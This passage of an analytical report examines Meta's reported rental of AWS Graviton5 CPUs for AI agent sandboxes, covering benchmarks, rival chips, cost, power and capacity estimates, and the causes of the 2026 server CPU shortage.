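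Graviton5 servers also have a new component called the Nitro Isolation Engine. It controls every virtual machine's access to memory and devices, and AWS has proved mathematically that it keeps customers' machines apart. Strong isolation could be useful for agents, which may run code that nobody has checked. However, the engine only separates virtual machines created by AWS's hypervisor. If Meta rents whole servers and divides them itself, Meta's software has to isolate the agents' sandboxes from each other.

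The third piece is the Elastic Fabric Adapter, a network device that lets programs on different servers exchange data with little delay by bypassing much of the operating system. Amazon called it essential for Meta's agents because large tasks must be coordinated across many processors. This seems inconsistent with how most agents work. A coding sandbox fits on a fraction of one server and exchanges little data with the model. A 70,000-token prompt is a few hundred kilobytes of text, which a 100-gigabit link carries in well under a millisecond. The adapter is more useful for scientific simulations and for databases spread over many machines. It also connects AWS instances to each other, so it would not speed up traffic between a Graviton server and accelerators in Meta's own buildings.

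### AWS's claims and the benchmarks

AWS claims that Graviton5 instances perform up to 25% better than Graviton4 instances in general, up to 35% better for web applications and machine-learning inference, and up to 30% better for databases. These figures presumably compare instances with the same number of cores, since a whole Graviton5 chip has twice as many as a Graviton4 chip. They are also best cases, although Amazon dropped the words "up to" in places when it updated its original announcement in June, and wrote that applications run 35% faster.

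Customers' results vary widely, and some are better than claimed. AWS quotes a gain of 19% from the engineering company KBR for image processing, up to 20% from Airbnb for search and 36% per core from Honeycomb, which compared the chips for 60 days on real incoming data. HubSpot saw some database queries finish in about half the time. These results are more credible because they come from real workloads, but AWS chose which customers to quote and is unlikely to have included unimpressed ones.

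Phoronix, a website that tests hardware with Linux software, found an average gain of 30% over Graviton4, according to the headline reposted in LinuxBot's *Graviton5 CPU Benchmarks*. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one extreme result from dominating. The gain is slightly higher than AWS claimed.

A standard Java benchmark gives a much less flattering result. SPECjbb2015 simulates the computer systems of a supermarket company and increases the number of requests until the server can't keep up. It has two scores. The first is the highest rate the server sustained. The second averages the rates at which it could still answer 99% of requests within five time limits, from 10 to 100 milliseconds. Infobell, an Indian IT company, ran the test on several AWS servers between November 2025 and June 2026:

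| Server | Chips | Cores | Highest rate | Rate within time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton5 | 1 | 192 | 494,180 | 376,725 |
| Graviton4 | 2 | 192 | 464,765 | 357,334 |
| Graviton4 | 1 | 96 | 255,915 | 198,582 |
| AMD EPYC | 2 | 192 | 651,743 | 224,400 |

In almost identical set-ups with the same number of cores, Graviton5 was only 6% ahead of Graviton4 on the first score and 5% ahead on the second, although SPEC's entry for the Graviton4 server lists a clock speed of 2.7 gigahertz, compared with 3.3 for Graviton5. Per core, Graviton5 was about 3% behind the server with a single Graviton4 chip, according to SPEC's figures for that server. The single-chip server ran an older version of Java.

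Memory bandwidth is the most likely reason. The two-chip Graviton4 server has 24 memory modules and Graviton5 has 12, so the older machine has more total bandwidth even though its modules are slower. SPECjbb2015 keeps every core busy and moves a lot of data, so Graviton5's lower bandwidth per core would hurt most there. Graviton5 did better when answers had to be fast, handling 12% more requests than the two-chip server under the strictest limit of 10 milliseconds.

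The AMD server reached a rate 32% higher than Graviton5's but did far worse within the time limits. The configuration probably explains the low time-limited score. SPEC also lists the same AMD server in a simpler arrangement of the benchmark, with a time-limited score of 442,189, nearly double the one in the table. Graviton5 also lost to AMD's EPYC Turin in a second set of Phoronix tests, though it beat Intel's Granite Rapids generation, according to LinuxBot's *Graviton5 Outperforming Intel Xeon Granite Rapids*.

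Both the 6% and the 30% gains are relevant to Meta. A server packed with database work or search indexes may behave like the Java test. Agents' sandboxes are often idle, which leaves more memory bandwidth for each tool that is running, so the 30% gain seems more likely on a server full of them.

A faster core would still make an agent finish only a little sooner. If a Graviton5 core does 30% more work per second, the clock-speed results of Adiletta and colleagues imply that the time spent outside the GPU would shrink by roughly 5% with one agent running and 10% with eight. This rough estimate suggests that the number of agents each server can hold matters more to Meta than the speed of a single core.

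### The alternatives

Meta could buy server CPUs from AMD or Nvidia, or from Arm, which besides licensing designs now sells a chip of its own called the AGI CPU. The newest AMD and Nvidia chips have considerably more memory bandwidth per core than Graviton5:

| Chip | Cores | Peak memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton4 | 96 | 538 | 5.6 |
| Graviton5 | 192 | 845 | 4.4 |
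| AMD EPYC 9996 ("Venice") | 256 | 1,638 | 6.4 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | about 1,200 | about 13.6 |

The AMD figures are calculated from AMD's white paper (2026), which lists up to 16 memory channels and up to 12.8 billion transfers a second. They assume the fastest memory the chip supports. Venice also has up to 1,024 MB of L3 cache, more than five times as much as Graviton5, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. Each Venice core can run two program threads at once. A Graviton core runs only one, so programs running at the same time never share a core's private caches, which makes their speed easier to predict.

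Nvidia took the opposite approach with Vera, which has fewer than half as many cores as Graviton5 but supplies each one with data much faster. In Phoronix's tests of scientific software, a server with two Vera chips and 176 cores beat AMD and Intel servers with 256 cores, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026). Scientific software often depends heavily on memory, so these tests suit Vera especially well.

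TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) reports AMD's claim that its 256-core EPYC system did 2.24 times as much work as an 88-core Vera system on a general benchmark. The EPYC system has 2.9 times as many cores, so even by AMD's numbers each Vera core did about 30% more work than each EPYC core.

Arm's chip is the only one of the group with published tests on agent workloads. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, reports Arm's claim that the chip outperforms AMD's EPYC 9755, from the Turin generation, by an average of 20% per chip on seven such workloads. Arm developed the method with Meta, OpenAI and Fujitsu, so the workloads may reflect what Meta runs, but Arm is not a neutral judge of its own chip. The claim of nearly double the performance per rack comes from a model of a full rack rather than a measurement, and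 depends on fitting more Arm chips than AMD chips into the same power supply. Udinmwen (2026), in *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers*, reports that a 24-kilowatt rack can hold up to 23 servers, at about one kilowatt each, and that the chip starts sandboxes up to 45% faster than another AMD chip, the EPYC 9965.

Graviton5 can't be compared this way because AWS doesn't give its power consumption in watts, though it calls the chip the most energy-efficient processor it has built. Customers who rent the chip don't pay the electricity bill directly, but power consumption still affects the price and how many servers AWS can fit into a building.

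These tests use different programs, and none compares Graviton5 directly with Vera, Venice or the AGI CPU, but they share EPYC Turin as a reference point. Graviton5 lost to Turin in Phoronix's comparison, while Vera beat Turin on scientific software and the AGI CPU beat Turin in Arm's tests. Meta therefore probably didn't choose Graviton5 for being the fastest chip on the market. The benchmarks fit better with Bshara's explanation that Meta chose it for what it delivers at its price.

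### Is it "purpose-built" for agents?

When Amazon announced Graviton5 in December 2025, it recommended the chip for gaming, databases, data analysis, application servers and chip design, and did not mention agents. It described the chip as purpose-built for agents in April 2026, when it announced the Meta deal, and again in June. The hardware was already finished in December, and Amazon changed its description after the market changed over the next few months.

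These features are typical of a good cloud server. Many cores on one chip help any company that runs lots of small programs, and a larger cache helps any company whose programs share a machine. Nitro has served ordinary AWS customers for years. Faster communication between cores helps databases more than sandboxes. The machine-learning claim is about running models rather than running the tools that agents use.

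The best argument for the phrase is that agents need an unusual combination of these features: many isolated environments, short bursts of work and reasonably steady speed. Graviton5 provides that combination and has 4 GB of memory per core, twice what Li and colleagues had on their Graviton3 server, so it would be fair to call the chip "well suited" to agents.

### Could it run a large model itself?

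A CPU can run a language model, and using the same server for the model and its tools would avoid moving data between machines. The obstacle is memory bandwidth. To produce one token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and a large model has far too many to keep in the cache. For a single user, the speed therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

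Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. If each weight is stored in one byte, generating each token requires reading 70 GB. Graviton5 has a memory bandwidth of 845 GB per second, which limits it to about 12 tokens a second (845 ÷ 70). Nvidia's B300 GPU has a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB per second, which limits it to about 114 tokens a second.

Real speeds are lower because no processor reaches its peak bandwidth. Vera sustained 90% of its peak in Phoronix's test, the highest share of any CPU the site had measured, according to NVIDIA. At 90% of its own peak, Graviton5 would generate about 11 tokens a second.

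At eleven or twelve tokens a second, Graviton5 would generate text faster than most people read, so a simple chatbot would be usable, but an agent would be very slow. The median answer on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied was 188 tokens, which would take Graviton5 about 16 seconds and the B300 less than two. A whole turn on that platform, including the tool call, typically took 8.3 seconds.

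Some large models use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, uses about 37 billion, which raises Graviton5's ceiling to about 23 tokens a second. The server's memory could hold all 671 GB of weights, while a single B300 has only 288 GB. Memory capacity is the CPU's only advantage. Storing each weight in half a byte would double the ceiling for both the CPU and a GPU, usually with some loss of quality.

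The CPU falls further behind the GPU when serving many users. A processor can read a weight once and apply it to dozens of users' requests, so the main limit becomes arithmetic instead of reading weights. A GPU's lead is much larger in arithmetic. Long prompts have the same effect because the processor handles many of their tokens together. Agents have long prompts, and Meta's could also have a vast number of users.

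Smaller models suit the chip better. Llama 3.1 8B, stored at one byte per weight, can generate at most about 106 tokens a second on Graviton5, which is enough to summarise a web page or choose between a few tools. Models that produce no text, such as those that turn documents into numbers for searching, rank posts or filter out spam, suit CPUs better still. Many have well under a billion weights, and an agent may call them between two steps of its main model. Even these compete with other work on the chip, since a model running at its maximum speed uses all the memory bandwidth, leaving none for the sandboxes beside it.

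## How much computing is this, and what might it cost?

If Meta rents 200,000 Graviton5 chips for three years, it would pay about $22 billion at AWS's lowest published three-year price. Meta is probably paying much less, but a total below $5 billion is hard to believe. The servers would need roughly 85 to 195 megawatts, at most a fifth of the power of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At two cores per sandbox, they could hold 19.2 million sandboxes at once.

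### From cores to core-hours

The "tens of millions of cores" are about 104,000 Graviton5 chips if the number is 20 million and about 469,000 if it is 90 million. Bloomberg's "hundreds of thousands" of chips, taken literally, means at least 200,000 chips, or 38.4 million cores if they are all Graviton5s. But the reporter could have used the phrase loosely for 104,000 chips, so 20 million cores remains possible.

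Computing costs can be measured per core-hour, the use of one core for one hour. If all 38.4 million cores ran continuously for three years (26,280 hours), they would provide about 1.01 trillion core-hours. Each billion dollars Meta pays therefore adds about 0.1 cents to the price of a core-hour. A $3 billion contract would work out to about 0.3 cents per core-hour, and a $10 billion contract to about 1 cent.

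### What AWS charges other customers

AWS's highest standard price is its on-demand price, which requires no commitment. According to RunsOn's *m9g EC2 instance family*, a 192-core M9g server costs $9.39 an hour in Ohio, northern Virginia and Oregon, or 4.9 cents per core-hour. The same server costs up to $12.13 an hour in Tokyo, but most of Meta's capacity is reportedly in the United States.

AWS gives its standard discount to customers that commit to a level of spending for one or three years, according to its *Compute and EC2 Instance Savings Plans*. Holori's *AWS m9g.24xlarge Price* (2026) lists the three-year price of half a server, with no payment in advance, as $2.13 an hour for a customer that commits to the M9g family and $2.38 for one that wants to be able to switch to other instance types. That is 2.2 or 2.5 cents per core-hour, about half the on-demand price.

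The table applies these prices to three possible orders. It assumes that every core is a Graviton5 core in an M9g server in the United States and that Meta pays for all of them for exactly three years.

| | 20 million cores | 38.4 million cores | 90 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton5 chips | 104,000 | 200,000 | 469,000 |
| Core-hours | 0.53 trillion | 1.01 trillion | 2.37 trillion |
| Cost at the on-demand price | $26 billion | $49 billion | $116 billion |
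| Cost at the three-year prices | $12–13 billion | $22–25 billion | $52–59 billion |

The on-demand figures are an upper limit, because a customer signing a contract of at least three years would not pay the price of a one-hour rental. The three-year figures are a better starting point, but they are still the prices for a customer renting a single server.

Choosing cheaper servers would lower the bill by about 14%. The C9g family has the same chip as the M9g but half the memory, and Holori's *AWS c9g.metal-48xl Price* (2026) gives a three-year price of $3.67 an hour for a whole server, compared with $4.26 for an M9g. At that price, 38.4 million cores would cost $19 billion instead of $22 billion. But memory is often the tighter limit for sandboxes, so the saving might not be worth it for Meta.

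### Why "billions" may be less than $22 billion

The Amazon executive who said "billions of dollars" would probably have said "tens of billions" if that were true, although the phrase could still describe $22 billion. If the true figure is well below $20 billion, Meta must be paying a lower price than the $22 billion estimate assumes, using fewer core-hours, or both.

A volume discount is almost certain, but its size is unknown. At half the three-year price, the 38.4 million cores would cost about $11 billion. A price of $3 billion would require a discount of 87%, on top of the discount that any three-year customer gets.

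AWS's prices for spare servers suggest that a $3 billion contract would be too large a discount. AWS rents out idle servers at a "spot" price, which varies with demand, and can take them back at short notice. In October 2026, RunsOn listed a whole bare-metal M9g server in Ohio at $0.94 an hour, exactly 90% below the on-demand price. The discount was the same in Sydney, which suggests that AWS doesn't let the price fall further. At $0.94 an hour, 200,000 servers would cost $4.9 billion over three years. If Meta paid $3 billion, it would be getting guaranteed capacity for less than AWS charges for servers it can take back.

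Spot prices are an imperfect guide. They vary widely by location and change quickly. The same bare-metal server cost $2.30 in northern Virginia and $4.24 in Singapore. For the standard 192-core version in northern Virginia, Holori's *AWS m9g.48xlarge Price* (2026) shows a spot price of about $3.43 in June, and by October it had halved to $1.69. AWS would also run out of spare servers long before it filled an order for 200,000. It can sell idle servers for little more than their running costs because it has already paid for them, but it has to buy the servers for Meta's contract and will presumably charge enough to recover that money.

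The cost of the hardware supports the same conclusion. Three billion dollars over three years is $15,000 for each of 200,000 servers. That would have to pay for the server and its 768 GB of memory, as well as the building, power and network. Amazon could recover part of the cost by renting out the servers after Meta leaves, but it would bear the risk that the price of old chips falls.

Gradual deployment could explain more of the gap. In June 2026, Wheatley still described Meta as "planning to deploy" the cores. If AWS adds them at a steady rate and reaches the full number at the end of the third year, Meta gets half the core-hours and pays half as much. If the build-up takes only the first year, the saving is a sixth. A 50% discount combined with the three-year build-up would cut $22 billion to $5.6 billion, which would still fit the description "billions". The savings from gradual deployment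 depend on the whole contract ending on one date. If Meta instead rents each server for three years from its delivery, a delay postpones the payments without reducing them.

The companies may also be counting cores differently. Each "virtual CPU" in AWS's price lists is a full core on Graviton, whereas on many Intel and AMD servers it is half of one, so that term shouldn't cause confusion here. The generation of the chips matters more. A Graviton4 chip has 96 cores, so 200,000 of them would have 19.2 million, just short of "tens of millions". Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* (2026) gives a three-year price of $3.91 an hour for 192 Graviton4 cores, only 8% less than for Graviton5. At that price, an order made up entirely of Graviton4 would cost about $10 billion, because it would have half as many cores as an all-Graviton5 order. But most of the order is presumably Graviton5, so older chips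 can explain only a little of the gap.

For 38.4 million cores, a contract worth between $5 billion and $15 billion seems most likely. The value would be near the lower end if Meta gets a large discount or starts slowly, and near the upper end if the discount is modest and Meta starts quickly. If the order is closer to 20 million cores, $3 billion to $8 billion would be an equally reasonable estimate.

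### How much power would the cores need?

AWS doesn't publish Graviton5's power consumption, but Arm's AGI CPU gives a reasonable estimate. Both chips have Neoverse V3 cores, and TSMC makes both with a 3-nanometre process. Arm rates the 136-core version of its chip at 300 watts. This rating, called thermal design power, is roughly the heat the cooling system must remove when the chip is working hard. It comes to about 2.2 watts per core, which would put Graviton5's 192 cores at about 424 watts.

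Other figures are close to this. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) gives 250 to 350 watts for a 128-core version of Arm's chip, depending on how the customer configures it. Scaled to 192 cores, that is 375 to 525 watts. AMD rates its EPYC 9005 series, which also has up to 192 cores, at no more than 500 watts. At 424 watts each, 200,000 Graviton5 chips would use 85 megawatts.

The memory, network cards, fans and power supplies need electricity too. Arm's design for an air-cooled rack allows 36 kilowatts for 8,160 cores, or 4.4 watts per core, twice the figure for the chip alone. The liquid-cooled rack it designed with the server maker Supermicro allows 200 kilowatts for 336 chips, which is also 4.4 watts per core. At that rate, 38.4 million cores would need 169 megawatts, or about 195 megawatts assuming the building's cooling and electrical losses add 15%.

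The true figure is probably below 195 megawatts. A rack's power budget is an upper limit, and cores that spend much of their time waiting for a model's next instruction use less than their rated power. Graviton5 also has 12 memory modules for 192 cores, while Arm's chip has 12 for 136, so each Graviton core has less memory hardware to power.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 195 megawatts for three years would cost about $360 million, less than 2% of the bill at the three-year price.

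Companies now plan AI data centres in gigawatts, so by power alone this is a modest order. It is larger relative to the number of CPUs such a data centre normally contains. Wong and Patel describe one of Microsoft's "Fairwater" sites, built for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, so the CPU and storage building has 14% of the combined power. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, put the usual number of CPU cores at 30 million per gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure*. At 4.4 watts each, those cores would use 13% of the gigawatt, close to the share at Fairwater. By Haas's ratio, a typical 1.3-gigawatt AI data centre would have as many cores as Meta's 38.4 million.

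Haas, whose company Arm earns money from CPUs, also said that agents would raise the requirement to 120 million cores per gigawatt. Meta's order would then be enough for only 320 megawatts. But 120 million cores at 4.4 watts each would use 530 megawatts, leaving less than half of the gigawatt for the accelerators. A data centre like that would be very different from any that these sources describe.

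### How many agents could they serve?

Neither company has promised that Meta will use every core for agents' sandboxes. If it did, and reserved two cores for each sandbox, a server could run 96 sandboxes and the 38.4 million cores could run 19.2 million. Each sandbox would have 8 GB of memory, at least twice the peak that researchers measured for coding agents.

A server can complete more tasks in a day than the number of sandboxes it can hold at once. If a typical session lasts ten minutes, one place on a server can host 144 sessions a day, but only if each begins as soon as the last one ends. Demand rises during the day and falls at night, so an operator that buys enough servers for the busiest hour will have empty places at other times. The next table shows how the daily total depends on the reservation and the share of time each place is in use.

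| Cores reserved per sandbox | Memory per sandbox | Sandboxes at once | Sessions a day, 25% in use | Sessions a day, 50% in use | Sessions a day, 100% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 9.6 million | 0.35 billion | 0.69 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 8 GB | 19.2 million | 0.69 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1 | 4 GB | 38.4 million | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 5.5 billion |

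With two cores per sandbox and half the sandboxes in use at any time, 3 billion people could each have a ten-minute session about every other day. Simple questions need no sandbox, so an order of this size could let Meta offer agents to a very large number of people. Hour-long sessions would cut the number of sessions per day to a sixth.

The cost per session is small. Holori's *AWS m9g.large Price* (2026) gives a price of 4.4 cents an hour for an instance with two cores and 8 GB of memory, under a three-year commitment. If each session had its own instance and half the instances were in use, a ten-minute session would cost about 1.5 cents, before any volume discount and excluding the cost of the model.

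Reserving whole cores is also wasteful. DeepSeek's sandbox system fits almost 13 sandboxes per core at its peak density. At that density, Meta's cores could hold about 490 million sandboxes, with about 300 MB of memory each. That is enough for a coding sandbox most of the time but not when its memory use peaks, so Meta would need packing software like TideSand.

### Which number matters most?

All of these results grow in proportion to the number of cores, and that number is uncertain by a factor of 4.5. The other assumptions widen the ranges by very different amounts:

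| Result | Lowest | 38.4 million cores | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | $1.3 billion | $22 billion | $59 billion |
| Power | 44 MW | 85–195 MW | 460 MW |
| Sandboxes at once | 5 million | 19.2 million | 1.1 billion |

The lowest cost estimate assumes 20 million cores, added gradually over the full three years, at the cheapest spot price. That estimate is too low to fit the executive's "billions." The highest assumes 90 million cores from the first day at the more flexible three-year price. The low power figure counts only the chips, while the high one includes whole racks and cooling. For sandboxes, the low figure assumes four reserved cores each and the high one assumes DeepSeek's density.

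The most useful disclosure would be the number of cores that AWS will have running for Meta at the end of each year. Core-hours could then be calculated almost exactly, and the power would be uncertain by a factor of just over two. The price would still be unknown, but dividing Meta's minimum payment by the core-hours would give the lowest price per core-hour that Amazon had agreed to if Meta used everything it reserved. Neither figure would help much in estimating the number of agents, which depends mainly on how many sandboxes Meta puts on each core.

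## Are AI agents causing a shortage of CPUs?

Agents are one of several causes of the shortage, and probably not the largest so far. Server CPUs became hard to get around the start of 2026, when Intel warned some customers of waits of up to six months. In October, Intel said supply could stay short into 2028. Intel and AMD attribute the shortage mainly to AI, and increasingly to agents. Their figures suggest that agents accounted for less than a fifth of spending on server CPUs in 2026, but perhaps as much as half of that year's growth. Factory problems, competition from accelerators for manufacturing capacity, expensive memory and early ordering also contributed.

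### What the chip companies claim

In March, Quartz wrote that a shortage of CPUs had surprised the industry, adding to the shortage of GPUs. Chip companies say the cause is AI's move from training models to running agents, which need more ordinary computing. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in April that customers were installing CPUs and accelerators "in a ratio that is moving back towards the CPU", according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). In November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud", according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026).

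Some analysts agree. In Network World's *Meta’s compute grab continues* (2026), Matt Kimball of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy said that CPUs do the scheduling and memory management for agents, so it made sense for Meta to secure a supply. But most of the numbers behind the claim come from companies that sell CPUs. Their sales have certainly grown quickly:

| Quarter of 2026 | Intel's data centre revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in AMD's server CPU sales |
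|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.1 billion | 22% | more than 50% |
| Second | $6.3 billion | 59% | more than 70% |
| Third | $7.3 billion | 78% | more than 100% |

*Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel's data-centre revenue grew in the third quarter at its fastest rate in 15 years. However, revenue also grows when a company raises its prices or sells larger chips. Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2026* reports that Intel's server volume rose by only 9% in the second quarter, while its average price rose by 48% because the mix of chips changed. If the average price had stayed the same, revenue would have grown by 9% instead of 59%. The investor Tunguz reports that prices rose by 27% while volumes fell, which fits Intel's first quarter. The 9% probably understates the growth in computing power, since a customer who replaces two small chips with one large one can end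 up with more cores.

AMD's growth came more from volume. Its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said in a June talk that about two-thirds of the growth came from selling more chips, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Sees Agentic AI Doubling CPU Opportunity as MI450 Nears*, an automated summary. But AMD was also taking business from Intel, and had reached 46% of the market by value in the first quarter, so the market grew more slowly than AMD did. Intel expected the number of server CPUs sold across the industry to grow by more than 30% in 2026 and again in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings*.

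Nvidia and Arm now sell standalone server CPUs. The research firm Futurum Group described Nvidia's plan to launch its Vera CPU separately from its GPUs in the first quarter of 2026. Arm introduced its AGI CPU in March, and in October Arm (2026) presented partners' designs for it, including a liquid-cooled rack that holds 128 of the chips. Neither account includes sales figures. The launches are evidence that both companies expect a large market, but not of its actual size.

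### Prices, waits and forecasts

Independent reporting confirms that CPUs are scarce. Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026) relays a February report from Reuters that Intel had warned some Chinese customers of waits of up to six months and that AMD's waits for some chips had reached eight to ten weeks. In the spring, TechSpot reported that one server manufacturer's waits had grown from two weeks to several months. Fusion Worldwide's *Server CPU Shortage 2026* put waits for Intel's chips in June at 8 to 22 weeks, and at six to eight months in parts of Asia. Fusion Worldwide distributes chips and was urging customers to buy quickly, so its figures are less trustworthy than those from Reuters.

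The research firm Omdia forecast in February that server CPU prices would rise by 11% to 15% during 2026, according to The Biggish's *Server CPU shortage hits as memory crisis deepens, 11-15% price increases expected* (2026). Intel told investors in April and July that it had raised prices. The April statement came the day before the Meta announcement, and Nellis mentioned it when reporting the deal.

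The shortage is uneven. For *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, Martin (2026) spoke to an executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel chips. The executive had not seen the shortage Intel described, and suspected that server makers such as Dell had reserved enough chips for ordinary businesses, while the largest cloud companies were asking for everything Intel had.

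Many large buyers now sign long contracts for CPUs. Futurum Group's *Intel Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Point to Agentic CPU Demand* describes agreements between Intel and customers including Google that typically last three to five years and cover volume and price. By July, Intel and AMD were reportedly pushing Chinese cloud companies into similar commitments (Hsiao, 2026, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*).

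Forecasts have risen even faster than sales. In November 2025, AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by 18% a year and reach $60 billion in 2030. Wccftech's *AMD Doubles Server CPU Forecast to $120 Billion* reports that AMD raised that figure to more than $120 billion the following May. By August, AMD expected growth of more than 50% a year and a market of about $220 billion, according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*. In October, Intel similarly estimated that the market would grow from $40 billion to more than $200 billion over five years.

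The forecast almost quadrupled in nine months, which makes it weak evidence about 2030, but the revisions show that the surge surprised the people selling the chips. Su told analysts that supply had been tight in the first half of the year because much of the demand was "unforecast".

### Why the number of CPUs per accelerator misleads

People who attribute the surge to agents usually cite the number of CPUs that data centres install per accelerator. Tunguz gives a ratio of one CPU to eight GPUs for training clusters and thinks agents are pushing it towards one to one, which would mean eight times as many CPUs per GPU. Martin's article also mentions a one-to-one ratio for autonomous agents.

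Ratios of CPUs to GPUs can mislead because CPUs differ greatly in size. Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores, Graviton5 has 192 and AMD's Venice has up to 256. A data centre with one Vera per GPU has three times as many CPUs per GPU as one with a 256-core Venice for every three GPUs, but almost the same number of cores per GPU (88 and about 85). Similarly, if an operator moved from one 192-core chip per eight GPUs to one Vera per GPU, the number of CPUs per GPU would rise eightfold, but the number of cores per GPU would rise only about 3.7-fold, from 24 to 88.

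Faster GPUs can also raise the ratio of CPUs to GPUs, even if nobody buys more CPUs. If a new GPU does the work of two old ones, an operator can install half as many and keep the same CPUs, which doubles the ratio.

The ratio also depends on which data centres one counts. Meta's Graviton cores are in AWS data centres, but they could run tools for agents whose models run on GPUs in Meta's own data centres, so counting only the CPUs near the GPUs would miss them. That count would also include CPUs that have little to do with agents. Each accelerator server needs a CPU, called a host or head-node CPU, to feed it data, even if the model only answers simple questions.

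Arm's Rene Haas counts cores per gigawatt of data centre capacity, which avoids the problem of chip size. He predicts a fourfold rise, but his company sells CPU designs. The measure also ignores speed, and a core in one chip can be much faster than a core in another.

In August, AMD forecast that the accelerator market would grow by more than 55% a year, to about $1.4 trillion in 2030, and the server CPU market by more than 50% a year. At those rates, CPU spending would fall from about 19% of accelerator spending in 2025 to about 16% in 2030. So AMD, which sells both and expects an enormous increase in agents, doesn't expect CPU spending to grow faster than accelerator spending. The number of CPUs per accelerator could still rise if accelerators become more expensive, but the forecast gives little support to the idea that AI spending is moving back towards CPUs.

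### Limited factory capacity

Some of the shortage comes from manufacturing limits. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Reuters reported in February that Intel was struggling with its manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out working. AMD depends on TSMC, which had given priority to AI chips and had little capacity left for CPUs.

Intel had serious problems that agents did not cause. In October, Tan told investors that the Intel 3 manufacturing process, which makes many of its newer server chips, still needed better yields and shorter production times. The whole industry was also short of advanced substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board. Then an explosion at an Intel plant in Israel killed two workers and closed the factory, which reduced shipments of older server CPUs.

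Factory problems can't fully explain the shortage, though, because the industry's sales were on course to grow by more than 30%. If factories were the only problem, the industry would be selling fewer chips than before or about the same number, as Intel roughly did in the first half of the year. Production grew quickly, but not as quickly as demand. The factories' limits explain why supply hasn't caught up, but not why customers wanted so many more chips.

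The AI boom would have made CPUs scarcer even if nobody used agents, because accelerators compete with CPUs for TSMC's most advanced production lines and for substrates. Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, named 3-nanometre capacity as one of the constraints, and Graviton5 is a 3-nanometre chip. Someone can therefore be right that AI is causing a CPU shortage and still overstate the role of agents.

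New CPU capacity will take time to build. Intel raised its planned 2026 capital expenditure to more than $20 billion, according to the July edition of its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). It is expanding a factory in Ireland and converting production lines in Oregon from PC chips to server chips, but 金融界's *AI需求推动，英特尔正把部分CPU产能从客户端产品转向数据中心产品* (2026) reports that neither project will start producing before the second half of 2027. AMD is more optimistic. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) quotes Su as expecting the company's data centre CPU business to roughly double in 2027, which would require many more chips from TSMC.

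### Expensive memory and early orders

When memory prices began to rise in China in late 2025, customers bought CPUs sooner so they could also buy memory before its price rose further, a distributor told Reuters. This may help explain why waits were already so long in February. But early purchases should reduce sales later in the year, and Intel's and AMD's growth instead accelerated in each quarter through September.

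Expensive memory has also raised PC prices and reduced sales. Intel's PC revenue fell by 5% in the third quarter, and the company expected it to fall another 20% from the third quarter to the fourth. Intel is giving some of the freed capacity to server customers, which should eventually help them. A lasting memory shortage would also limit how many servers could be built, so it is unlikely to cause continued growth in CPU sales.

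Buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. Fusion Worldwide reported that Intel's distributors were filling only about 40% of their backlog. A customer who needs 100 chips and expects to receive 40% of an order has a reason to ask for 250. Unfilled orders are therefore a poor measure of demand. Sales figures are more reliable because they count chips that customers bought, but customers can store those chips instead of using them. Ramsay said AMD was working with customers to match their CPUs to the memory and GPUs they had, partly to avoid hoarding.

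The long contracts make false orders riskier, at least where the customer must pay for the chips regardless. They could also encourage companies to reserve capacity for growth that never comes. Demand can weaken quickly, as Tan said PC makers' orders had over the two months before the October call. Server customers had shown no such change by early November. Su said those customers had the land and power for AMD's planned AI systems in 2027 and that their other preparations were going ahead. That is AMD's view of its own customers, but stockpiling alone is unlikely to explain three quarters of accelerating sales.

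### Old servers and ordinary cloud growth

Companies also have to replace old servers. *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* (Anthony, 2026) says that limits on data centres' power influence when they do so. A company that can't get more electricity can replace several old servers with one efficient new one and use the power it saves for accelerators. AI then encourages the purchase, although the new CPU may run the same software as the old ones, such as payroll.

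AMD's sales to ordinary businesses are the best evidence that agents aren't behind all the growth. They grew by more than 70% in the second quarter and more than doubled in the third, as did its sales to cloud companies. If agents were the main cause, sales to cloud companies, which run most agents, should have grown much faster. The executive who spoke to Martin said business customers were not yet building data centres for autonomous agents. That executive's customers may not be typical, and both sales figures were raised by higher prices and by AMD taking business from Intel. Even so, replacing old equipment and running ordinary software probably explain a large part of the business sales.

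Ordinary growth in cloud computing is a weaker explanation for the surge. Cloud companies have been adding customers and services for many years, so AMD's forecast of 18% growth a year, made before the surge, presumably included that growth. Ordinary growth also would not explain why Su described the demand as unforecast.

### Could better software end the shortage?

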